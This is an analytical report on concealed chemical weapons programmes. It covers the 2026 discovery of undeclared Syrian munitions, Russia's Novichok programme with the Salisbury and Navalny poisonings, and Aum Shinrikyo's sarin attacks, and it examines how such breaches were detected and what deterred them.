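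In January 2026 officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March three more, which held over 7,500 pages. By June Syria said it had facilitated 32 visits and supplied more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Such documents could help inspectors estimate P and L in the equation above, which they cannot do from samples alone.

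The search was difficult even with a willing government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. On 17 March 2026 the OPCW's staff left Syria because of the regional war that had begun when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They resumed work there only after security improved.

### The finds of May 2026

In early May an OPCW team went to several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. Within weeks the OPCW reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

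The published counts mostly agree. Demir (2026), in *CBRN event in Syrian Arab Republic on Tue 26th May 2026*, reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW listed 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The total of 79 comes from Syria's figures and is consistent with both the OPCW's "dozens" and Abdulghany's figure of more than 70.

In September the American representative told the UN Security Council that the recovered munitions awaiting destruction were empty. They still count as chemical weapons under the CWC. Searchers also found precursors for sarin, equipment for mixing and storage, and hexamine, the additive that had helped investigators recognise Syrian sarin. Together these are the parts of a working capability, though its size depends on how much precursor there was.

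The designs matter more than the numbers because they link the weapons to earlier attacks. According to Sampson (2026), in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, the bombs were of the type that Syrian aircraft dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. In 2020 the Executive Council told Syria to declare where it had kept the munitions for the Ltamenah attacks. In 2026 inspectors examined the same kind of bomb at sites Syria had never declared. This is what one would expect if it was right to infer from Syria's use of chemical weapons that it still possessed them.

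A matching design does not show that these bombs came from the same batch as the 2017 bombs, or who ordered the attacks. Abdulghany points out that a prosecutor must prove that a particular official knew of the stock, helped to hide it or ordered its use. The captured documents may help. Syria has detained 18 people, including senior officers and former experts from the research centre behind the programme. In September it told the Security Council that it was preparing a first trial over chemical attacks.

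Syria's new leaders also stood to gain from the discovery. They had fought Assad, and evidence against him helps them win sanctions relief and reconstruction money, as Abdulghany acknowledges. Syrian experts took a leading part in the search. But faking the discovery would have required dozens of specialised bombs and rockets, a supply of precursors and a convincing paper archive. It is much more likely that the old government left the material behind.

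### Russia's objections

Russia has questioned whether the finds belonged to the former government. In June its representative told those celebrating the discovery to "cool their ardour". In September he praised Syria's cooperation but said he had seen no clear evidence that the finds were the former government's. He argued that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of the country and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons.

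It is reasonable to ask whether a loose cylinder or a drum of chemicals belonged to Islamic State, but much less reasonable to ask this about the aerial bombs, because the group had no air force. Some of the sites were also near the coast, most of which the government held throughout the war.

Russia also accuses the OPCW of dragging out the dispute for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. Assad's officials weakened that charge each time they amended the declaration, because they were conceding that the previous version had been incomplete.

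Russia's complaint about rapid destruction deserves more attention. In October 2025 the Executive Council agreed that, in exceptional cases, Syria could destroy newly found weapons quickly where they lay. Russia called this a dangerous precedent. Experts cited in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* warned that weapons might be stolen, which is a good reason to act quickly. But destroying the weapons also destroys evidence. Abdulghany, who has no sympathy for Assad, wants inspectors to document the sites and preserve samples before anything is destroyed. The OPCW has said that its plans must protect evidence of past attacks.

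### Destruction and Syria's return

On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the items found. On 9 July the Executive Council approved a plan for verifying destruction at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and restored Syria's voting rights. Sixty-seven states sponsored that decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus, with Russia's support.

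The 2021 terms required Syria to complete everything the Council demanded in 2020 before it got its rights back. Syria had not done so, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open. In November 2025, the OPCW's members had loosened the condition by allowing the Council to take progress into account, and they specified that this set no precedent.

This gave up some leverage, but the original condition may have been impossible to meet. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes an interview in which Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed Israeli air strikes and the wider war. Every bombed store and missing cylinder adds an unknown amount to L, and a government can't declare stocks that its predecessor hid and others later bombed.

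In August inspectors oversaw the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the bombs were category three weapons, a class that covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. Syria had listed 54 bombs in May. The other 12 may still be in storage, or the two counts may have included different things.

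On 23 November a Syrian minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced that a first chemical "missile" had been destroyed (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). It was perhaps one of the 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The next day Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, said that in early November a team had identified more equipment that it believed was for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

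The OPCW's monthly report on Syria got a new title that week. According to a catalogue kept by CBW Events, it now concerns "any Remnants of the Assad-Era Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme". The new wording distances the present government from the weapons, though the government is still legally responsible for finding them.

### What the inspections achieved

The inspections removed most, by weight, of what Syria is known to have had. Several dozen empty munitions are little compared with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. That comparison could change, because teams had visited only a minority of the suspected sites by May 2026, and the OPCW has still not ruled out large undeclared quantities.

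Losing the declared stock may also have limited what the air force could do. Seven of the ten later attacks attributed to the government involved chlorine, and none of the ten killed as many people as Ghouta. A shortage of sarin could explain both facts. But chlorine is also harder to trace, so a government with plenty of sarin might have preferred it anyway.

The OPCW's less visible achievement was to keep questions about Syria's declaration open. Governments could have accepted the declaration in 2014, when the last declared chemicals left the country, and some would have been glad to. But the OPCW continued to report discrepancies every month. It kept samples, a list of unresolved issues and a growing file of suspected locations. Arias said in December 2024 that the organisation knew far more than it had in 2013 and was much better prepared.

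None of this stopped Assad's government from keeping a capability and using it.

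## Russia's Novichok programme and the poisonings of Skripal and Navalny

Russia also gave the OPCW an incomplete declaration. When it joined the CWC in late 1997, it declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than any other country, but left out its Novichok agents. Syria amended its declaration when inspectors found gaps, whereas Russia has never admitted to the OPCW that it had Novichoks.

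### Foliant

In May 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a programme, code-named Foliant, to develop nerve agents that would be more toxic, more stable and easier to produce than existing Soviet ones. Leitenberg points out in *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* that this was legal at the time. Chemists at the state institute GosNIIOKhT, working in Moscow and at a closed site at Shikhany, made hundreds of related compounds. The Soviet military accepted at least one of them for use.

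A second decree, in March 1983, ordered binary versions, in which two less toxic ingredients form the agent only when they mix. According to Leitenberg, the government wanted ingredients that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals so that it could evade inspections under a future treaty. The CWC opened for signature ten years later. In 1986 the Soviet Union built a pilot plant for Novichoks at Nukus, in Uzbekistan, and in April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced an end to all production of chemical weapons. Four years later he secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to three men for developing Novichoks and making them at the pilot plant. One of the three, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, later ran the Russian commission responsible for the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

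GosNIIOKhT and its branches had about 6,000 employees, most of whom probably never worked on Foliant. Those who did kept it secret for 20 years. Vil Mirzayanov, who revealed it, had been responsible for protecting the secret. His last post was head of the department for countering foreign technical intelligence, according to *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* by Hughes (2025), the British judge who investigated the Salisbury poisonings. Mirzayanov described the programme in Moscow newspapers in September 1991 and September 1992, and other scientists later confirmed it. In bilateral talks in 1994, Russian officials admitted to the United States that Russia had developed Novichoks, but said the work was legitimate.

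### Why the schedules left Novichoks out until 2020

Western governments that knew about the Novichoks did not try to put them on the CWC's schedules. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they wanted to protect their sources and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help other countries to make them. Leitenberg instead attributes the omission to timing. Negotiators had settled the schedules by the end of 1991 and the rest of the treaty by September 1992. By his account, the first information on the agents arrived that October, and nobody wanted to reopen the talks. Timing may well explain the omission in 1992, but secrecy better explains why governments left the schedules alone for the next 25 years.

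Novichoks were nonetheless illegal under the general purpose criterion, and Russia had to declare them. But inspectors prepare for the chemicals on the lists, and in April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz were still urging the OPCW to train and equip its inspectors to test for Novichoks.

Governments acted only after the Salisbury poisoning. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied ever having researched Novichoks, responded with its own list, which included a Novichok compound missing from the Western proposal and two families of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Russia first blocked the Western proposal. In September 2019 it dropped the part of its list that the OPCW's staff thought did not qualify, and in November the members adopted both proposals by consensus.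 The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

Members did not have to declare Novichok facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury poisonings, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany. It linked the decision to the end of its programme to destroy its chemical weapons, which is plausible. As Costanzi and Koblentz point out, demolishing the centre before June 2020 would also free Russia from declaring the place where its chemists had first developed the agents.

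### The declared stockpile and what remained

On 27 September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, more than half of all the chemical agent members had ever declared. The Salisbury attack five months later used an agent that Russia had not declared.

Outsiders never had a good idea of the size of the Soviet chemical weapons stock. Leitenberg records that between the 1960s and the mid-1980s American estimates put it at about 400,000 tons and British estimates at about 300,000. Russia later declared roughly a tenth of the American figure. Lev Fyodorov, a Russian chemist, claims that the Soviet authorities had buried far more than that at several hundred sites. Either the estimates were badly wrong, or the government disposed of several hundred thousand tons without other countries being able to measure it.

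Intelligence and journalism provide some evidence that work on Novichoks continued. In April 2018 Mark Sedwill, Britain's national security adviser, told NATO that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities in the 2000s. In October 2020 Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and RFE/RL published a year-long investigation alleging that the programme had continued under cover of civilian research. The Moscow Times' *Russia Continued Developing Novichok After Program's Official Closure, Investigation Says* summarises the evidence, much of it from phone records. Sergei Chepur, the head of one state institute, made at least 65 calls and texts between May 2017 and September 2019 to the commander of Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Phone data also indicated that he was at GRU headquarters days before the Salisbury attack.

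Chepur told the reporters to "stop lying to everyone", and Moscow denies the accusations. The phone records show who spoke to whom, but not what the laboratories were making. The use of a Novichok in England was better evidence that Russia still had these agents.

### Salisbury

Sergei Skripal was a former GRU officer whom a Russian court had convicted of treason. In 2010 Russia pardoned him and released him to Britain in a prisoner exchange. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia, who had flown in from Moscow the day before, collapsed on a bench in the centre of Salisbury. Someone had put a Novichok on the outside handle of his front door.

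The Skripals' doctors first diagnosed opiate poisoning. A colleague trained in chemical weapons suggested that night that it might be a nerve agent, but did not press the point. Salisbury is close to Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, whose chemists identified the agent in the victims' blood. By 13 March Britain had told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials.

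An OPCW team then took its own samples, and laboratories in other countries confirmed the identification and found the agent almost free of impurities. Kelle notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW confirmed it was the chemical Britain had reported, but did not call it a Novichok. The purity suggests that a state made the agent but does not show which one. Hughes was sure it was Russia, partly because of Foliant and partly because of evidence he heard in secret.

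Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that one of the OPCW's laboratories had found a chemical absent from Russian nerve agents. The chemical was related to BZ, an incapacitating agent. Marc-Michael Blum, who headed the OPCW's own laboratory at the time, explained that the OPCW adds a known chemical to the material it sends out for testing, and that this was the chemical the laboratory had found. Hughes accepted this explanation.

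The suspects were three men who arrived from Moscow on 2 March under the names Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. Hughes was sure that the names were false and that all three belonged to Unit 29155. Petrov and Boshirov made four trips to the area around Skripal's house over two days, each time heading away from the city centre. Around midday on the Sunday they were off camera for 16 minutes, long enough to reach Skripal's door.

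Investigators also found traces of the agent in the pair's London hotel room, on a window latch and a basin. The men never returned to the hotel after the attack, so they must have had the agent with them beforehand. However, the laboratory found slight contamination on the outside of the equipment it used to process the hotel swabs. The swabs were in sealed glass jars, and Hughes thought it more likely than not that the traces on them were genuine.

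In September 2018 President Vladimir Putin publicly appealed to the two men to come forward. They told the Russian news channel RT that they sold sports supplements and had gone to Salisbury as tourists, but that snow and sleet had cut their visits short. Their account does not explain why they made four trips to a residential area. Hughes suspected that neither the men nor their superiors had expected people to believe the story, and called it more like "a formal denial for public purposes".

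Russia has also suggested that Britain staged the attack. According to Hughes, British officials would have had to learn on the Saturday that the two men were going to Salisbury, choose Skripal as the victim, and then count on the men walking to his neighbourhood.

### The bottle in Amesbury

On 30 June 2018, in the nearby town of Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner Dawn Sturgess a boxed bottle labelled as Nina Ricci perfume. She put some on her wrists, quickly collapsed and died on 8 July. Rowley fell ill later on 30 June and survived. Paramedics suspected a nerve agent, but the police insisted on treating his case as a drug incident. The Novichok in the bottle was 97 to 98 per cent pure, and British tests showed it was highly likely to be from the same batch as the agent used in Salisbury.

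Nobody knows where Rowley got the bottle. Years of addiction and the poisoning had left him with a poor memory, and his accounts to the police contradicted one another. Hughes set them aside and relied instead on the timing of rubbish collections. Petrov and Boshirov flew home on 4 March, and Salisbury's public and commercial bins were all emptied within a week, so the bottle is very unlikely to have stayed in one until June. Rowley probably found it within days of the attack and took it with him, perhaps without noticing, when he moved to Amesbury in May.

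If that is right, enough nerve agent to kill many people lay among a man's belongings for nearly four months. Police were investigating an attack with the same substance in the same area, but had no way of knowing it was there until someone opened the box.

### Who ordered the attack, and why a Novichok

Hughes was sure that the three men were acting on instructions, and concluded that Putin must have authorised the operation. In the reasoning he made public, he inferred this from how the Russian state works. Few people there could have had access to a Novichok. Skripal had a presidential pardon, and officers were unlikely to override it because of a private grudge. Killing him abroad also risked serious reprisals, so nobody would have tried it without approval from the top.

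This is a strong argument that senior officials approved the attack. It is less direct evidence about Putin himself, because Hughes does not publicly cite an order or a witness to one. He also considered secret evidence about responsibility, which outsiders cannot assess. Russia took no part in the inquiry. L'Orient Today's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-spy, UK inquiry says* reports that Russia has always denied involvement and calls the accusations anti-Russian propaganda.

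Hughes also concluded that the attack was most likely meant to demonstrate Russian power to audiences at home and abroad. Professional agents could probably have made Skripal's death look like an accident. Instead, they chose a Soviet-developed nerve agent that investigators were almost certain to find once they tested the victims. Lawless recalls in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* that an earlier British inquiry had already found that two Russian agents killed the defector Alexander Litvinenko and that Putin had "probably approved" the operation. Whoever planned the Salisbury attack therefore had good reason to expect that Britain would blame Russia.

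Some evidence points the other way. The attackers used false names and a disguised bottle, and they were on a flight home before anyone realised there had been an attack. The first diagnosis was also wrong, so detection may have been less certain than Hughes thought. But the precautions mainly helped the men get out of Britain, and they would have needed that help even if Moscow wanted the world to know. The planners may also have had no message to send and not minded if Britain found out.

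### The two poisonings of Alexei Navalny

Alexei Navalny, a prominent Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The crew made an emergency landing in Omsk, where doctors treated him. His family and supporters persuaded a court to let them move him to Berlin, and German tests found a Novichok. After sending its own team, the OPCW (2020) reported that his blood and urine contained traces of a nerve-agent-like substance similar in structure to chemicals added to Schedule 1 less than three months before he fell ill. According to Hughes, the substance itself was not one of those chemicals, which suggests it was a new Novichok.

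Russia says tests in Omsk found no toxic substance, and complains that it never had access to the samples tested abroad. If Russia is right, the OPCW's laboratories in Sweden and France were both wrong and Navalny's long coma has no explanation. Two UN special rapporteurs concluded in 2021 that Russia was responsible, while Hughes made no finding on the case. Detection depended heavily on luck, because foreign laboratories might never have tested Navalny if the crew had flown on to Moscow or the court had refused the transfer.

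Navalny returned to Russia, where the authorities imprisoned him. He died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that samples from his body were smuggled abroad. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published on 14 February, said that the five countries' laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in the samples and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have killed him.

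Epibatidine causes seizures and paralyses the breathing muscles. Researchers once studied it as a painkiller, but the lethal dose is too close to the useful one. In DW's *The frog poison that killed Alexei Navalny likely lab-made* (2026), Mirzayanov says the toxin probably came from a laboratory and that his old institute had worked with natural toxins.

There is less public evidence than in the Novichok cases. The OPCW did not collect the samples. The joint statement gives no measurements and does not explain who took the samples or how they left Russia, perhaps to protect the people involved. Agreement among several laboratories makes a testing error unlikely, but it could not reveal tampering before the samples reached them. Apart from the toxin, the strongest evidence against Russia is that Navalny died in its custody.

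Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said that the ministry would comment once it had seen the test results and formulas. But Russia had already called the finding a planted story, so this was not a fair request. Its embassy in London called the accusation "necro-propaganda". According to *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Russian diplomats were saying by March that Western secret services must have poisoned Navalny, which is hard to reconcile with a natural death.

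Korczynski, Germany's deputy representative to the OPCW, also told the Executive Council that the case revealed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme. That claim goes beyond the evidence. A toxicologist quoted by Meduza says a fatal dose might be too small to see, so one laboratory could have made enough. A single death cannot show whether Russia had more than a vial, though even a vial would breach the CWC.

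### Were these hidden breaches?

Russia hid its production and possession of Novichoks well. As in Syria, the clearest proof that the state still had the agents came from victims.

The poisonings are harder to classify. Russia denied carrying out the Salisbury attack, but few Western governments doubted that it had. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, who study covert action, call this implausible deniability. A denial can be useful even when most people disbelieve it, because it gives friendly governments a reason not to act and domestic media something to report. Meduza notes that several Russian publications covered the 2026 finding on Navalny only after Zakharova had rejected it.

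If a leader wants other people to recognise an attack, the condition for when a breach pays has to change. So far exposure has counted only as a cost. Let S be what the leader gains when others recognise who was responsible. The leader gets S only if outsiders detect the attack and accept the attribution, so the breach pays when

B + d × a × S > d × a × r × C

which is the same as

B > d × a × (r × C − S)

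When S is larger than r × C, the right-hand side is negative, and better detection makes the attack more attractive. With the invented numbers used earlier for a breach by use, r × C is 30 units, so this would happen if the message were worth more than 30. Visibility would then deter the attack only if other governments increased the penalty.

The penalties for Salisbury were large by diplomatic standards. Twenty-eight countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025). British prosecutors charged the three suspects, whom Russia refuses to extradite. DW reported that Britain imposed sanctions on the whole GRU after Hughes published his report. The measures taken in 2018 did not prevent Navalny's poisoning two years later.

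OPCW members have been more cautious. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, complained in February 2026 that they had not started an OPCW investigation, although they had made statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council and formally asked it for clarification. The following month Germany again asked Russia for answers.

Whoever killed Navalny in prison seems to have wanted to keep the cause secret rather than send a signal. Epibatidine has no public association with Russia, officials said that he had died naturally, and the state controlled his body. The cause stayed secret for two years. The 2020 poisoning falls between secrecy and signalling, since the agent was a Novichok but the attack took place inside Russia, where the authorities could expect to control the hospital and the tests.

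These are only the cases that investigators recognised. If they recognise a share q of all such poisonings, n known cases imply a total of about n/q. Skripal and the two attacks on Navalny make three known cases, so the total would be about 3 if q is close to 1 and about 10 if q is 0.3. The known cases aren't enough to estimate q, but a case in Bulgaria suggests it may be below 1. An arms dealer fell ill there in 2015, and reporting cited by The Moscow Times attributes his poisoning to Unit 29155, but journalists made the connection only after the Salisbury attack.

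## Aum Shinrikyo's sarin and the Matsumoto attack

Private groups can also make chemical weapons in secret. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, first made sarin in 1993 and killed people with it in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. Chemists identified the poison within a week, but the police suspected one of the victims. On 20 March 1995 Aum attacked the Tokyo subway.

### A chemical plant in a religious compound

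Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), the most detailed account of the weapons programme. These members were recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and some had reason to play down their own part.

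Aum had to work in a peaceful country with a large police force, unlike Islamic State, which controlled territory when it used mustard agent in Syria. Aum's legal status as a religious corporation helped. Tokyo's government at first refused to register it because parents complained that it had taken in their under-age children. The government gave way in August 1989, after members confronted officials, held demonstrations and threatened to sue. Registration brought tax advantages and some legal protection against state interference, and it made the police more reluctant to act on complaints.

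By then Aum members had strangled a follower who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The killers left an Aum badge in the flat, but the police did not find the bodies until 1995.

Aum bought land, chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled, and the purchases looked like ordinary business. Some were barely disguised. Masami Tsuchiya, the group's leading chemist, told Danzig and colleagues that he had ordered laboratory equipment through a company openly affiliated with Aum because he did not think the work was illegal. He said his superiors had told him that Aum needed a sample of sarin to help defend itself against a gas attack.

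Tsuchiya made the first few grams of sarin in July 1993 at Aum's compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. His superiors then asked for 70 tonnes. They put the production plant in a building called Satyam No. 7, where about 100 members eventually worked. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Other Violent Incidents*, a Japanese government summary of the cases in which courts convicted Asahara, Aum nearly completed the plant and operated it until late December 1994.

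Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum never managed to produce sarin at the plant. All the sarin it used came from much smaller laboratories, which would have been far harder to notice from outside. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant in the programme, thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

### Smells, leaks and failed attacks

The police disrupted Aum's weapons work once without knowing it existed. In 1990 Aum used a front company to buy land in the village of Namino, where it secretly planned to make chlorine gas. Residents were furious when they learned who the new owner was, and in October the police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in the purchase. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities.

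A second opportunity came in June 1993, when foul smells spread from Aum's building in Kameido, Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 41 complaints on 30 June and 118 the next day. Some residents were vomiting. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious danger from outside. Aum had been spraying a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax bacteria from the roof. According to Bleek, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

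Aum's first uses of sarin also escaped notice. In November and December 1993 its members twice tried to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a rival religious movement. The first attempt had no effect. During the second, their truck caught fire and one of the attackers was badly poisoned. In May 1994 they put sarin on the car of a lawyer who was helping people leave Aum. He fell ill but survived. Use is easier to detect than production only when it hurts enough people or when a doctor recognises that a victim has been poisoned.

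### The night of 27 June 1994

Aum was fighting a lawsuit in Matsumoto and expected to lose, so Asahara decided to kill the judges. *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* (Olson, 1999) reports that all three lived in the same small dormitory. Late in the evening his followers parked a truck nearby and released sarin for about ten minutes. A light wind carried it into the surrounding houses and flats. The judges survived, though police listed at least one of them as a casualty.

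Seven people died within a day or so. An eighth, Sumiko Kono, never regained consciousness and died in August 2008, so some accounts give seven deaths and others eight. The injury figures differ because sources count different things. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* cites 272 people treated on the day, including eight rescuers. The Public Security Intelligence Agency gives about 140 injured, based on criminal trial records, while *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660.

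On 3 July, six days after the attack, the police announced that the poison was sarin. They had identified it quickly, since they had no reason to expect a nerve agent in a residential street, but the identification gave them no information about who had made it.

### Why the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono

Sumiko Kono's husband, Yoshiyuki, was a machinery salesman whose house stood next to the car park. He was the first to call for help, after his dogs had gone into convulsions in the garden and his wife had collapsed. The Japan Times (2014) puts his call at 11.09 p.m. and the next victim's call 29 minutes later. Yoshiyuki spent a month in hospital.

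The police found sarin in Kōno's pond, and pesticides and chemicals for photography and pottery in his house. These finds seemed to fit the accident or lone culprit that investigators were looking for. But anyone living beside the place where Aum released the gas would have had contaminated property, and would probably have been among the first to notice something wrong. Nippon.com's profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki* points out that nobody could have made sarin from the chemicals in his house. Identifying the poison should therefore have weakened the case against him.

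Instead, the police leaked their suspicions and the press presented him as guilty. He received hate mail, and an angry crowd met him when he left hospital. Gardner (2004) writes in *The Sentencing of Asahara* that the police also pressured his children and lied to them. The police never charged him. News organisations apologised about a year after the attack, and the Nagano police, who had led the investigation, did so in 2002.

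### How the evidence led to Aum

Some investigators, however, were finding evidence that pointed to Aum. Nippon.com's *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* summarises a 2025 book about their work by Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau. In early August 1994, the head of the Nagano police told Kakimi that one of the injured was a judge hearing a case involving Aum, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Around the same time, Kanagawa police investigating the Sakamoto family's disappearance found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the Matsumoto attack.

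Residents near the compound had complained of a strange smell in July. At the end of September the Kanagawa police told the national agency about fumes there that had killed vegetation. On 7 October the agency ordered soil samples, and on 16 November its laboratory reported finding a breakdown product of sarin. Danzig and colleagues instead say that the police took the samples after an accident at the plant in November. Kakimi's chronology is probably more reliable on this point because it draws on police records.

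This was strong evidence that someone had made or spilled sarin near the compound. It did not prove that Aum had attacked Matsumoto, but the judge and the purchases made Aum a much better suspect than Kono. The public knew none of this, and Kono remained under suspicion.

Nine days later Kakimi's bureau drew up a plan to search Aum's premises with 600 investigators, starting with the case of a former nurse whom Aum had confined. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports that senior officials discussed the plan for an hour on 15 December and decided it was premature. Three days earlier, Aum members had killed a man in Osaka with VX because they thought he was a spy.

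On 1 January 1995 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the discovery of sarin residue in Kamikuishiki. Aum expected a raid and began destroying its chemicals. Nakagawa recalled not sleeping for the first three days. Members covered the outside of Satyam No. 7 with plastic sheeting and put a Buddhist statue at the entrance. The report therefore deprived the police of evidence, but it also led Aum to destroy most of its arsenal. Nakagawa kept some of an ingredient for sarin.

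In late February the police decided to search in early March, now with about 3,000 investigators. On 28 February Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary office employee in Tokyo, to find out where his sister was hiding, and he died in their custody. The abduction gave a case of their own to Tokyo's police, who had the people and equipment for a large raid. On 17 March they and the national agency effectively settled on 22 March for the search, but they were still arguing over the arrangements at another meeting two days later.

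### The Tokyo subway

By 18 March Asahara had learned that a raid was likely and ordered his followers to prepare more sarin, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Six members of the Tokyo police belonged to Aum, so one of them may have warned him. On the morning of 20 March five of his followers released the sarin on trains that passed through Kasumigaseki, the station beside the police headquarters. They probably hoped to prevent the raid, though Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara also wanted a catastrophe that would confirm his prophecies.

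The attack killed 13 people, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. More recent accounts give 14, because another victim died in 2020. The agency counts more than 5,800 injured, all of whom received compensation under a law for Aum's victims. The Tokyo police received 6,226 injury reports. Danzig and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people suffered serious physical injuries, but some survivors still had problems with memory and coordination more than seven years later. Aum made the sarin in a hurry, and it was only about half as pure as the batch used in Matsumoto. The lower purity probably saved many lives.

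The police raided Aum's premises on 22 March, as planned, and found the chemical weapons laboratory. They arrested Asahara in May. A Tokyo court sentenced him to death in 2004.

| Date | Event | What the police knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 1993 | Aum first makes sarin | Nothing of the sarin |
| November 1993 | Aum first uses it, without effect | Nothing of the attack |
| 27 June 1994 | Matsumoto attack | An unknown poison had killed residents |
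| 3 July 1994 | Police identify sarin | The agent, but not its maker |
| Early August 1994 | Police learn of the judge and the purchases | First good reasons to suspect Aum |
| 16 November 1994 | Laboratory reports residue near the compound | Strong evidence of production |
| 20 March 1995 | Tokyo subway attack | Enough to have planned a raid |
| 22 March 1995 | Police raid Aum's premises | Physical proof of a weapons programme |
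| 27 February 2004 | Court convicts Asahara | Responsibility proved in court |

Police found sarin residue in soil near Aum Shinrikyo's compound sixteen months after the group first produced sarin. They found it 142 days after the Matsumoto attack and 124 days before the subway attack. Almost half of the 266 days between the attacks therefore came after the police had detected the hidden production.

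### Could the police have stopped Aum earlier?

Danzig and colleagues point out that Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed evidence of some other crime before they could search. That is only part of the explanation, because preparing a murder was already a crime. Asahara was later convicted over the sarin plant itself because he had intended it for mass murder. But the police would have had to show what the sarin was for, and in November 1994 they could not yet prove that Aum had attacked Matsumoto. A ban on possession would have removed that difficulty. Japan passed one in April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

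The CWC was not yet in force. If it had been, it would have helped mainly by requiring Japan to outlaw chemical weapons for private citizens as well as for the state. Its controls might also have drawn attention to some of Aum's purchases. International inspectors would probably not have found the plant, since Japan could not have declared a site it did not know about.

Better information sharing between police forces could have helped the investigation sooner. Until Kariya's abduction, only the police of Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa had jurisdiction over cases involving Aum, and none of them had all the information. Lawyers opposed to Aum say they told the Kanagawa police in April 1994 that Asahara's sermons mentioned sarin. If the Nagano police had known this in June, they might have asked much earlier which of the victims Aum wanted dead.

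The Tokyo police were waiting for a crime in their own area, but Aum had already committed at least two in Tokyo. On 2 December 1994, members attacked a man in Nakano with VX because he had sheltered a former follower. On 4 January 1995, they used it in Minato against the head of an association of Aum's victims. If doctors or detectives had recognised these attacks as poisonings by Aum, the Tokyo police could have joined the investigation up to three months earlier.

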